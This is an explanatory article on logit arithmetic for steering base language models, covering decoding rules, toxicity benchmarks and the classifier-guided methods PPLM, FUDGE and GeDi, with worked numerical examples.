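# Logit arithmetic for controlled text generation before instruction tuning

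## Background: next-token scores and the problem of steering a base model

Logit arithmetic is a way of controlling what a language model writes without changing the model. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logit arithmetic adds or subtracts another model's scores and uses the combined scores to choose the next token. For example, subtracting the scores of a model trained on insults makes insults less likely.

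Researchers worked out most of the technique between about 2019 and 2022, on models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. These were base models, trained only to predict text, much of it from the web, and not to follow instructions. A base model continues text in the style it is given, whether that is a recipe or a tirade. Anyone who wanted polite, cheerful or on-topic text needed another way to steer the model, and adjusting its next-token scores was the easiest one available.

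### From scores to text

Write z(v) for the logit of token v. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model's vocabulary had three tokens instead of the usual tens of thousands, and the text so far were "The new neighbour is". Let the logits be 2.0 for "friendly", 1.5 for "quiet" and 1.1 for "trash". Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 3.00. Dividing each by their sum, 14.87, gives probabilities of about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which the division would cancel.

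A decoding rule then uses the probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, here "friendly". Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step, which can find a continuation that is more probable as a whole than the greedy one. This suits translation, as *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) points out, because the task heavily constrains the output. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "trash" one time in five. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax; a value below 1 widens the gaps between them and favours the top tokens.

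Open-ended text generation needs some randomness, but not too much. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages with each decoding rule, and measured the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 12 means that the model gave each token a probability of one in 12, on a geometric average. Human continuations scored 12.38. Greedy decoding scored 1.50, and 74 per cent of its passages ended by repeating the same phrase in a loop. Beam search scored 1.48, with loops in 29 per cent of passages. Pure sampling scored 22.73 and produced gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues traced the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens whose probabilities the model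 estimates badly. Each of these tokens is improbable, but there are so many that sampling often picks one.

Truncation removes that tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Choosing k is difficult because some contexts allow hundreds of sensible next words and others allow only one. Nucleus sampling varies the number of tokens kept, using the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen value p. With p at 0.7, the nucleus in the example is "friendly" and "quiet", at 0.625 and 0.375 after rescaling; with p at 0.9, all three tokens are kept. In the GPT-2 experiment, nucleus sampling with p at 0.95 gave a perplexity of 13.13 and loops in 0.36 per cent of passages, both close to the human figures. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason for truncation in *Closing the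 Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

The greedy result shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluent text, since the worst text in the experiment had nearly the lowest perplexity. Steering papers therefore tend to report diversity as well, measured as the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) divided by the length of the text. Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 measure this for single tokens, pairs and triples. Looping text scores badly on these measures, but random words would score very well, so neither perplexity nor diversity is reliable on its own.

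Truncation also leaves the neighbour's problem where it was. At a probability of 0.20, "trash" is nowhere near the tail.

### Adding scores multiplies probabilities

Subtracting 1.1 from the logit of "trash" lowers its exponential from 3.00 to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Its odds (its probability divided by that of everything else) therefore drop from about 1/4 to about 1/12. The softmax formula implies that adding any number c to one logit multiplies that token's odds by exp(c) and keeps the remaining tokens in the same proportions to one another.

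Adding a second model's log-probabilities, log q(v), to the logits z(v) changes every token's score at once. Since exp(z(v) + log q(v)) equals exp(z(v)) × q(v), the new distribution is p(v) × q(v), rescaled to total 1. Adding the second model's logits instead gives the same result, because they differ from its log-probabilities by the same constant for every token. Multiplying the second model's scores by a number α before adding them raises q to the power α, so a user can adjust that model's influence by changing α.

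Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, had studied such products well before anyone applied them to GPT-2, and set them against the more familiar mixture, a weighted average of distributions. The difference shows up clearly with three tokens. Let the second model be one trained on courteous text, with "trash" at 0.01:

| Next token | Base model | Second model | Average | Product |
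|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.528 |
| quiet | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.445 | 0.467 |
| trash | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.005 |

Averaging the two models' probabilities is equivalent to choosing one of the models at random to supply the token, so "trash" keeps at least half of its old probability even if the second model gives it almost none. Multiplying the probabilities instead means that a low probability from either model nearly rules the token out.

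Hinton argued that a mixture can't be sharper than the models that go into it, whereas a product can be much sharper than any of them, because each expert may rule out different possibilities. In his example for sentences, one expert enforces tense agreement, another subject-verb agreement, and a third the usual order of adjectives. Multiplying sharpens the distribution even when the second model adds nothing new. Averaging the base model with a copy of itself changes nothing, but multiplying the two raises the probability of "friendly" from 0.50 to 0.66, as would setting the temperature to one half.

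Subtracting log-probabilities divides one distribution by another. Hinton noted that an expert's output only has to be positive, not a probability, so a ratio of two probabilities can serve as an expert. But division is riskier than multiplication. Suppose a token has a probability of one in 1,000 under the base model, one in 1,000 under the added model, and one in 100,000 under the subtracted model. Dividing the added model's probability by the subtracted model's multiplies the token's weight by 100, even though both probabilities come from the tail, where the estimates are worst.

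### Toxic text from harmless prompts

Among kinds of unwanted text, toxic text received the most attention in these years. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, the test that later steering work adopted. They took sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus, scored each for toxicity, and drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the scale. They then split each sentence in two and used the first half as a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average. Of the 99,016 prompts, 77,272 score below 0.5 and count as non-toxic.

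The scores come from Perspective API, a free service of Google's Jigsaw unit that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues checked the scores against their own judgement and found 88 per cent agreement on 100 web documents and 80 per cent on 100 passages by GPT-2. The API's scoring has since changed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that rescoring these same prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

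Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) at a temperature of 1. They then computed two metrics that recur throughout the literature. Average maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

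On the non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more than a thousand times larger but no less toxic, at 0.52 and 0.50. On toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.88 for GPT-2 and 0.87 for GPT-3. The toxicity probably comes from the training data. By the same score, 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's corpus were toxic, and a model that imitates its corpus well will also reproduce the toxic part.

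A prompt labeled "non-toxic" can still come from a toxic sentence, though. Half of the full sentences that Gehman and colleagues drew scored 0.5 or more, but only 21,744 of the prompts did, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are the opening halves of toxic sentences. Some of the innocent-looking prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". The test is much harsher than a random sample of web text would be.

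Telling a base model to stop was also unreliable, because it treats an instruction as more text to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, acknowledged that language systems at the time still largely struggled to perform a new task from simple instructions, and scale alone did not fix this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3. Their training also reduced toxic output. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) later reported that toxicity was lower after instruction tuning in all four of the Llama and Gemma models it compared with their base versions.

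### What one in two means over 25 tries

*DExperts* (Liu et al., 2021), which introduced one of the main methods of logit arithmetic, repeated the measurement with GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and got a toxicity probability of 0.52. This is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts, so the rate per attempt can be far lower.

Suppose every prompt carried the same chance q that a single continuation is toxic. All 25 are then clean with probability (1 − q)^25, and setting this to 0.48 gives

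q = 1 − 0.48^(1/25) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 per cent. Prompts differ, of course, and that pushes the average up, since a bad prompt that yields five toxic continuations counts only once. If three quarters of the prompts had a rate of 2 per cent and the remaining quarter 8.5 per cent, the toxicity probability would again be 0.52 and the average rate 3.6 per cent. A more lopsided split would raise it further. In the extreme case, with half the prompts always toxic and the rest never, it would be about 50 per cent, so the published figure is compatible with 3 or 4 per cent without proving it.

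The toxicity probability depends heavily on the number of attempts. At q = 2.9 per cent, the same model would have had a toxicity probability of 0.95 with 100 attempts per prompt instead of 25.

Three per cent is still a lot. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, reported that 0.4 per cent of the model's unprompted texts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 0.8 per cent of its training text. *GLaM* (2021), on another large model, judged that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for an application. A phone keyboard or an email assistant makes so many suggestions that this rate would often produce toxic ones.

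### Retraining, control codes and a first adjustment of the logits

One obvious remedy was to train the model further on clean text. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) had named a second phase of ordinary pretraining on text from a chosen field domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT. They wanted to improve how well the model RoBERTa classified texts such as biomedical papers and news. Gehman and colleagues used the same method for detoxification. They ranked the web corpus by toxicity and trained GPT-2 for three more passes on the least toxic 2 per cent, about 150,000 documents.

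They also tried several methods that need less compute. The table gives their results on non-toxic prompts. The last column shows the result of applying the equal-prompts calculation above to the toxicity probabilities. Perplexity is that of the altered model on held-out web text, not the perplexity of its own output.

| Method on GPT-2 | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity on web text | Implied rate per continuation |
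|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.48 | 18.04 | 2.6% |
| DAPT on clean text | 0.37 | 0.23 | 18.57 | 1.0% |
| "Non-toxic" label before the prompt | 0.49 | 0.44 | 18.91 | 2.3% |
| Ban on a list of swearwords and slurs | 0.48 | 0.43 | not reported | 2.2% |
| Fixed shift of the logits | 0.46 | 0.39 | 19.00 | 2.0% |

DAPT was clearly the best of these methods and caused almost no increase in perplexity, but nearly a quarter of harmless prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. It also requires access to the model's weights and separate training for every model and every attribute. Liu and colleagues observed that such training was becoming infeasible for most researchers at the scale of GPT-3.

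The label in the third row is a small version of a control code. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, to use such codes on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or the name of a Reddit forum. CTRL therefore learned the probability of a text x given a code c, written p(x|c), which makes it a class-conditional language model. With the code Horror and the prompt "A knife", it generated text about a scream and a spider. With the code Reviews and the same prompt, it generated text saying that the knife "is a tool and this one does the job well", along with a rating of 4.0.

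The codes have to be in place before training starts, and training CTRL took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. The codes are also weaker than the knife example suggests. Gehman and colleagues ran CTRL with its Wikipedia code and found that harmless prompts still had a toxicity probability of 0.44, compared with 0.50 with the code for general web text. When Liu and colleagues used the Reviews code with a five-star rating on prompts of neutral sentiment, 62 per cent of the continuations were positive, compared with 50 per cent for unsteered GPT-2. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) also argued that a code is of little use for specifying what a model should avoid, and that the output tends to resemble the code's source whatever the prompt.

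The last row of the table shows the simplest form of logit arithmetic. With GPT-2 frozen, Gehman and colleagues learned how strongly each token in the vocabulary is associated with toxic or non-toxic text, then added that vector, multiplied by 3, to the logits at every step. This worked better than the word list and took very little computation. But the vector is fixed, so it lowers the logit of "trash" by the same amount in a sentence about bin collection as in one about the new neighbour. A correction that differed between these contexts would have to be recomputed from the text so far.

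## Reweighting tokens with a classifier: PPLM, FUDGE and GeDi

A classifier that takes the text so far as input can adjust the logits according to the context. PPLM, FUDGE and GeDi, which appeared between 2019 and 2021, all steer GPT-2 with such a classifier. They start from the same formula and differ mainly in how they avoid the computation it would require.

### Bayes' rule for the next token

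Let s be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, and a the attribute, for instance politeness. The base model supplies P(v | s), the probability of v after s. The user wants P(v | s, a), the probability of v given that the text is polite. The chance of getting both the token and the attribute factors in two ways:

P(v, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(v | s, a) = P(v | s) × P(a | s, v)

Dividing by P(a | s) isolates the wanted term:

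P(v | s, a) = P(v | s) × P(a | s, v) / P(a | s)

The denominator is the same for every candidate v, so it drops out once the results are rescaled to sum to 1:

P(v | s, a) ∝ P(v | s) × P(a | s, v)

A token's steered probability is therefore proportional to its base probability times the probability that the text is polite once that token is added. A classifier can estimate the second factor, leaving the base model unchanged.

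In the earlier example, "The new neighbour is", the base probabilities are 0.50 for "friendly", 0.30 for "quiet" and 0.20 for "trash". Suppose a classifier estimates the chance of a polite text at 0.9 after "friendly", 0.8 after "quiet" and 0.1 after "trash". Multiplying each base probability by the classifier's estimate gives 0.45, 0.24 and 0.02, which sum to 0.71. Dividing by this sum gives the new probabilities, 0.63, 0.34 and 0.03. The sum is the denominator omitted earlier, and it equals the chance that the unsteered model would have produced a polite text from this point.

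The rule adds log 0.9, log 0.8 and log 0.1 (−0.11, −0.22 and −2.30) to the three tokens' logits. The classifier is therefore another expert in a product of experts, and its three numbers don't have to sum to 1. If it returned the same number for every token, the next-token probabilities would not change.

Many systems also raise the classifier's probability to a power ω, which multiplies its logarithm by ω. Bayes' rule corresponds to ω = 1, and a higher value gives the classifier more weight than the rule justifies.

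### The cost of scoring every candidate

This general kind of reweighting was already known as weighted decoding. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), a paper on chatbots, describes a version that adds to each word's log-probability a weighted sum of features of that word, such as how common it is. This takes little compute, but someone has to express the attribute as properties of single words, which is hard for politeness and harder for a rhyme scheme.

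A classifier for whole texts removes that restriction but requires much more computation. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary in a single pass, whereas an ordinary classifier scores one text at a time. To obtain P(a | s, v) for every v, a program has to append each candidate token to the text and run the classifier again. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so generating a 20-token continuation would take about a million classifications.

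### PPLM: changing the hidden state

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which doesn't score candidates. It uses the classifier's gradient to push the model's internal state in the direction that makes the attribute more likely.

A transformer such as GPT-2 stores vectors, called keys and values, for every earlier token at every layer, and the past influences the next token only through them. Call this store H. For each new token, PPLM goes through these steps:

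1. It runs the model forward and computes log P(a) with the attribute classifier.
2. It runs backward to find how log P(a) would change with each number in H, then shifts H a small step in the direction that raises log P(a).
3. It repeats this, usually 3 to 10 times in all.
4. It computes new logits from the shifted H and samples a token.

The classifier can be tiny compared with the language model, which for Dathathri and colleagues was a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. To control topic, they used a list of words and took P(a) to be the total probability that the model gives to those words at the next position. To control sentiment, they trained a single layer, with about 1,000 parameters per attribute, on the average of the model's hidden vectors.

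Unchecked, the gradient steps soon produce text that satisfies the classifier but reads as nonsense. PPLM limits this by penalizing the KL divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between the modified and original next-token distributions. It also samples from a blend of the two, proportional to p̃^γ × p^(1−γ), where p̃ is the modified distribution, p is the original, and γ is between 0.8 and 0.95.

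That blend is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so it counts as logit arithmetic. But PPLM does its steering earlier, in the hidden state, so later papers used it as the comparison from outside logit arithmetic. This steering requires the model's weights and gradients. Users of GPT-3 couldn't apply PPLM to it because, at the time, they could reach the model only through an interface that offered no gradients.

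Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient steps separately from a much simpler trick, which was to generate several texts and keep the one that the classifier scores highest. Human annotators judged the results:

| Method | On topic | Wanted sentiment | Fluency of the sentiment texts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several unsteered texts | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
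| Gradient steps | 46.9% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steps, best of several texts | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the control came from the gradient rather than from selecting among samples. GPT-2 seldom turns to religion or space after an opening like "The issue focused", so there is rarely an on-topic text to select. The gradient also made related words more likely, even when they weren't on the topic's word list. With the science list, the model wrote about a question that had puzzled philosophers before it reached the first listed word, "laws". In one comparison, 47.8 per cent of full PPLM's texts were on topic, against 35.7 per cent for a weighted-decoding baseline that multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11.

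For sentiment, selection alone did as well as the gradient and did not reduce fluency. Positive and negative texts are both common in GPT-2's output, so a few samples usually include one of each.

In the same paper, Dathathri and colleagues tested the Bayes formula directly as a baseline. They multiplied GPT-2's probabilities by those of the sentiment classifier and sampled from the top five tokens. A separate classifier found the wanted sentiment in 52.2 per cent of the texts, the same as for unsteered GPT-2. They concluded from such comparisons that shifting the hidden state works better than reweighting the output.

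The problem is more likely to lie in the classifier than in the formula. The classifier averages hidden vectors over the whole text, so after 20 tokens a new one contributes only a twenty-first of the average. Its probability must therefore be nearly the same for every candidate token, and multiplying all the token probabilities by nearly the same number barely changes the distribution. The baseline also didn't raise the classifier's probability to a power, which would have magnified the small differences.

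PPLM's record on toxicity is mixed. Dathathri and colleagues found that PPLM cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent on trigger strings that others had designed to provoke racist output. With three ordinary one-word prompts, each the name of an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10 to 6 per cent for one and from 12 to 4 per cent for another, but rose from 8 to 10 per cent for the third. When Liu and colleagues retrained the classifier for GPT-2 Large and tried harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the toxicity probability was 0.518 with PPLM and 0.520 without steering. PPLM was so slow that they tested it on only 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000.

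### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

*FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) returned to the Bayes formula and used a better classifier. Yang and Klein started from the problem that the classifier has to judge a fragment, although politeness, formality and rhyme are properties of the finished text.

FUDGE therefore trains its predictor on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of 30 tokens yields 30 examples, from 1 to 30 tokens long, all labelled formal. The trained predictor estimates the probability that a text beginning with a given prefix will turn out formal, which is P(a | s, v) when a is a property of the finished text.

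FUDGE limits computation by using a small predictor, an LSTM (an older and lighter kind of network than a transformer), and scoring only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest. It adds the predictor's log-probabilities to the logits of those tokens and then samples from them. In a test on topics, raising the cut-off from 200 to 400 tokens increased a measure of on-topic vocabulary only from 0.59 to 0.61. With 100 tokens, the measure was 0.54.

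In the most demanding test, Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. To succeed, the new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed), rhyme with the first line, and end a sentence. A program checked all three conditions.

FUDGE trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2, which contained almost no correct couplets. At each step, it added the log-probabilities from all three predictors to GPT-2's logits. This assumes the three conditions are independent given the text, which is roughly true here.

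| Source of the second line | Success | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned for the task | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning. Its near-tie with Shakespeare, whom Yang and Klein included as a joke, means little because the checker fails his lines for loose rhymes, syllables he drops to fit the metre, and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary.

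One successful line shows the benefit of predicting how a line will end. After a first line ending in "fear", FUDGE produced "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." After "That's", the seventh syllable, "clear" would have rhymed but ended the line two syllables short. A classifier that scored only the next word would have had no basis for favoring "pretty". FUDGE's predictors estimate how the line could still end, and "pretty" leaves exactly one syllable for the rhyme.

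PPLM may have scored zero because its metre and rhyme predictors were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that GPT-2's last hidden layer holds little usable information about how words sound. FUDGE's predictors take the text as input, so they don't depend on what the base model represents.

Perplexity rose to 70.9, 60 per cent above that of unsteered GPT-2, and the grammar score fell. Part of the rise in perplexity is unavoidable, because lines that scan and rhyme are rare in GPT-2's output and even a perfect sampler restricted to them would have to choose less probable words. Shakespeare's lines have a perplexity of 333.8, which shows that perplexity is a poor measure of the quality of verse.

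FUDGE was compared with PPLM on topic control, using PPLM's seven topics and 20 openings. Annotators judged 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 45 per cent of PPLM's, with fluency ratings of 4.16 and 4.05. Generating the 420 texts took 15 minutes with FUDGE and a few hours with PPLM. Reweighting the output could evidently beat shifting the hidden state, but the comparison was uneven. FUDGE's predictor was trained on 10 million texts, while PPLM used word lists that required no training, and PPLM ran without the step that picks the best of several samples.

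Yang and Klein also tried adding a plain bonus to the logits of the listed words, which took effect rather abruptly. On a trial list of fantasy words, a bonus of 1 or 2 produced only 0.02 listed words per text, while a bonus of 4 produced 0.57 and a bonus of 8 produced 1.90. At 8, however, the texts collapsed into repetition and Dist-1 fell from 0.33 to 0.04, even though perplexity improved from 34.7 to 14.5. On the seven test topics, even a bonus of 4 was too large, and annotators rated the fluency of those texts at 2.50 out of 5.

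FUDGE had a smaller effect on vaguer attributes, such as formality. In translations from conversational Spanish, it raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 16.98 to 17.96. Rewriting the finished translations with a style-transfer model raised formality to 0.96 but lowered BLEU to 7.87, which indicates that much of the meaning was lost.

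The method fails when the predictor is wrong or when the token the attribute requires isn't among the base model's top 200. The predictor must also use the same tokens as the base model. Adding the outputs of several predictors is correct only if their attributes are independent. For topics, Yang and Klein had to scale down the sum over the word list, because a text about space needn't contain every space-related word.

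Other researchers kept the same rule but looked for scorers that were better or needed less computation. According to *ECO Decoding* (2025), Director gave the language model a second output layer that returns an attribute probability for every token in the vocabulary at once. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) lists successors such as reward-augmented decoding, which replaces the classifier with a reward model.

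### GeDi: two language models' worth of scores as a classifier

GeDi (short for generative discriminator), developed by Krause and colleagues, classifies all 50,000 candidate tokens without a second output layer. It uses a class-conditional language model of the same kind as CTRL, which gives the probability of every next token under a control code in one pass. One pass with the wanted code c and another with the opposite code c̄ provide enough information to classify every candidate.

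Bayes' rule does the conversion. Write P(s, v | c) for the probability that the class-conditional model gives to the text s followed by v under code c. Then

P(c | s, v) = P(c) × P(s, v | c) / [P(c) × P(s, v | c) + P(c̄) × P(s, v | c̄)]

Each P(s, v | c) splits into P(s | c) × P(v | s, c). The first factor covers only the tokens already written, so it is a single number computed in earlier steps. The second is the model's ordinary output, a list of probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Combining two such lists, one per class, gives 50,000 classifications, one for each possible next token. GeDi then multiplies these into the base model's probabilities, as in the general formula.

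Krause and colleagues had objected that CTRL's control codes are of little use for saying what to avoid. GeDi's second code also addresses this problem because it represents the unwanted class. The higher the guide's probability for a token under that code, the less weight GeDi gives the token.

### What both classes share cancels

Comparing two codes has a further benefit. Suppose the guide has learned from film reviews with the codes "positive" and "negative", and has to steer a base model that is writing a story. The text so far is "It was a", which fits both codes equally well, and only four words can follow:

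| Next word | Base model | Guide, "positive" | Guide, "negative" | P(positive) | Steered, ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| great | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| dull | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The guide gives "film" a high probability under both codes because the word is common in reviews, so its presence is not evidence of sentiment. Its P(positive) is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50), or one half, and its steered probability stays at 0.05. "Great" is four times as likely under "positive" as under "negative", so its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.40, while that of "dull" falls.

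Without the second code, the guide's bias toward certain words would affect the story. Multiplying the base probabilities by the "positive" column alone would raise the probability of "film" from 0.05 to 0.13. Generating the text with the guide alone would raise it to 0.50.

Krause and colleagues tested this with a guide trained on film reviews and prompts taken from books. When the guide generated the text itself, 55 to 65 per cent of the texts were film reviews. When the same kind of guide steered GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, only 2 to 16 per cent were.

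The cancellation isn't perfect, as the upper end of that range shows, because it removes only what the two classes have in common. A word like "unwatchable" belongs to film reviews but also carries a sentiment, so its probabilities under the two codes differ and GeDi will still reweight it. The two sets of training texts also have to match in everything except the attribute. If the positive reviews were mostly of comedies and the negative ones mostly of horror films, a guide trained on them would push the story towards comedy.

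### Length normalisation, the exponent and the filter

The formula must be modified to work on longer texts. P(s, v | c) is a product with one factor per token, so small preferences accumulate. If each of 50 tokens is 1.2 times as likely under "positive" as under "negative", the odds in favour of "positive" reach 1.2^50, or about 9,100 to 1. The next word then barely changes the classifier's output. A word that is ten times more likely under "negative" still leaves P(positive) at 0.9989, while one that is ten times more likely under "positive" gives 0.99999. These probabilities are nearly equal, so multiplying by them has almost no steering effect.

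GeDi therefore normalises by length, raising each class's probability for the text to the power 1/t, where t is the number of tokens. This replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. (The exponent also includes a learned scale, which the figures here omit.) In the same situation, the two words now give a P(positive) of 0.533 and 0.556. The classifier is no longer saturated, but multiplying by these probabilities would favour the positive word by only 4 per cent.

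The exponent ω widens the gap again:

P(v | s, c) ∝ P(v | s) × P(c | s, v)^ω

Krause and colleagues set ω to 30. This raises the ratio between the two words, more exactly 1.042, to 1.042^30, or about 3.4. Without length normalisation, the same exponent would have given the positive word an advantage of only 3 per cent.

Together, the two repairs make the exponent's effect overwhelming early in a text and mild later on. At the first token, where t is 1, the same pair of words would have a P(positive) of 0.91 and 0.09, and raising these to the power 30 makes the ratio between them about 10^30. The resulting distribution is also no longer the one Bayes' rule prescribes. Yang and Klein remarked that GeDi performs strongly but relies on several heuristics.

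GeDi also filters the tokens, because one that the base model strongly favours can keep some probability even when the guide gives it a low P(c | s, v). The filter ranks the tokens by P(c | s, v) and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they hold at least a share ρ of the reweighted probability. It also keeps every token whose P(c | s, v) exceeds a threshold τ, so that it never discards a clearly suitable word, and removes the rest. With ρ at 0.9, the filter would keep "great", "long" and "film" in the table above, which together hold 0.90 of the probability, and drop "dull".

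### Training the guide to tell the classes apart

Ordinary language-model training doesn't make for a good guide. The usual loss rewards the model for predicting each token of a text given its code:

L_g = average of −log P(token | earlier tokens, code)

Most tokens in a film review are the same whether the review is positive or negative, so a model can greatly reduce this loss by learning what reviews look like in general. GeDi uses only the difference between the model's predictions under each control code, which accounts for a small part of the loss.

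Krause and colleagues added a discriminative loss. It applies the Bayes formula to each complete training text and rewards the guide for recovering the right label:

L_d = average of −log P(code | text)

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, λ × L_g + (1 − λ) × L_d, with λ between 0 and 1. L_d, the discriminative loss, makes the guide's predictions differ more between the two codes. L_g, the generative loss, is still necessary because L_d depends only on the ratio between the codes' probabilities, so a guide could achieve a low L_d while giving absurd probabilities to individual tokens. During steering, GeDi computes that ratio for every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that never followed a similar text in training.

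### Speed, toxicity and collapse

GeDi removed most of PPLM's overhead. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT2-XL alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. GeDi increases generation time by a little over half, while PPLM multiplies it by about 50. GeDi's guide was a medium-sized GPT-2, so two passes through it take less compute than one through GPT2-XL. PPLM has to run the large model forward and backward several times for every token.

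People also rated the toxicity of 100 texts per model on a scale from 1 to 3. GPT2-XL averaged 1.45, and two versions of GeDi averaged 1.17 and 1.13. Measured from the lowest possible rating of 1, these are reductions of about 62 and 71 per cent. The gap between the two versions is too small to mean anything, since it would result from just four of the 100 texts scoring one point lower.

Other groups also found that GeDi controls the attribute well, but they measured a much larger loss of fluency. On harmless prompts, Liu and colleagues found that GeDi cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.520 to 0.217 but raised the perplexity of the output from 25.45 to 60.03. Their own method, DExperts, did better on both measures. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared methods for controlling sentiment on GPT-2 Medium, sampling from the top 200 tokens each time. GeDi produced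 the wanted sentiment in 94.23 per cent of texts and PPLM in 69.06 per cent. But GeDi's perplexity was 169.86 against PPLM's 34.89, and annotators rated its fluency at 2.60 out of 5 against 3.56.

Zhong and colleagues called this failure attribute collapse. As the exponent rises, control improves and fluency holds up at first, then drops suddenly. They illustrate the cause with the opening "The painting". Suppose a guide gives "good" a probability of 0.1 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, and gives "of" 0.03 and 0.05. P(positive) is then 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", a ratio of 2.4. "The painting good" is ungrammatical, so a base model would give "of" a much higher probability. With an exponent of 1, that difference easily outweighs the factor of 2.4 favouring "good". With an exponent of 30 and no length normalisation, the factor is over 300 billion, and "good"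 ends up more likely than "of" whatever the base model's probabilities are.

The film-review example has the same weakness in a milder form. Raising ω from 1 to 3 increases the probability of "great" from 0.40 to 0.66 and reduces that of "long" from 0.45 to 0.29, although "long" is neutral. Neutral words, including most of those that connect the parts of a sentence, keep their proportions to one another as ω rises, but as a group they lose probability to words that express the attribute.

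To prevent the collapse, Zhong and colleagues replaced each of the guide's probabilities p with −1/ln p, which narrows the differences between tokens. In the example, P(positive) becomes 0.667 for "good" and 0.46 for "of". Their system then reached 96.82 per cent accuracy at a perplexity of 26.66. The example can't fully explain the improvement, because they ran the system with an exponent of 140, at which even the narrower gap would favour "good" over "of" by a factor of about 10^22. They acknowledge that they have not established why the change works.

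They found that without the change, only about 1 per cent of the 200 most probable tokens in the steered distribution at high exponents were also among the top 200 of both the base model and the guide's classifier. The change kept this figure at around 10 per cent.

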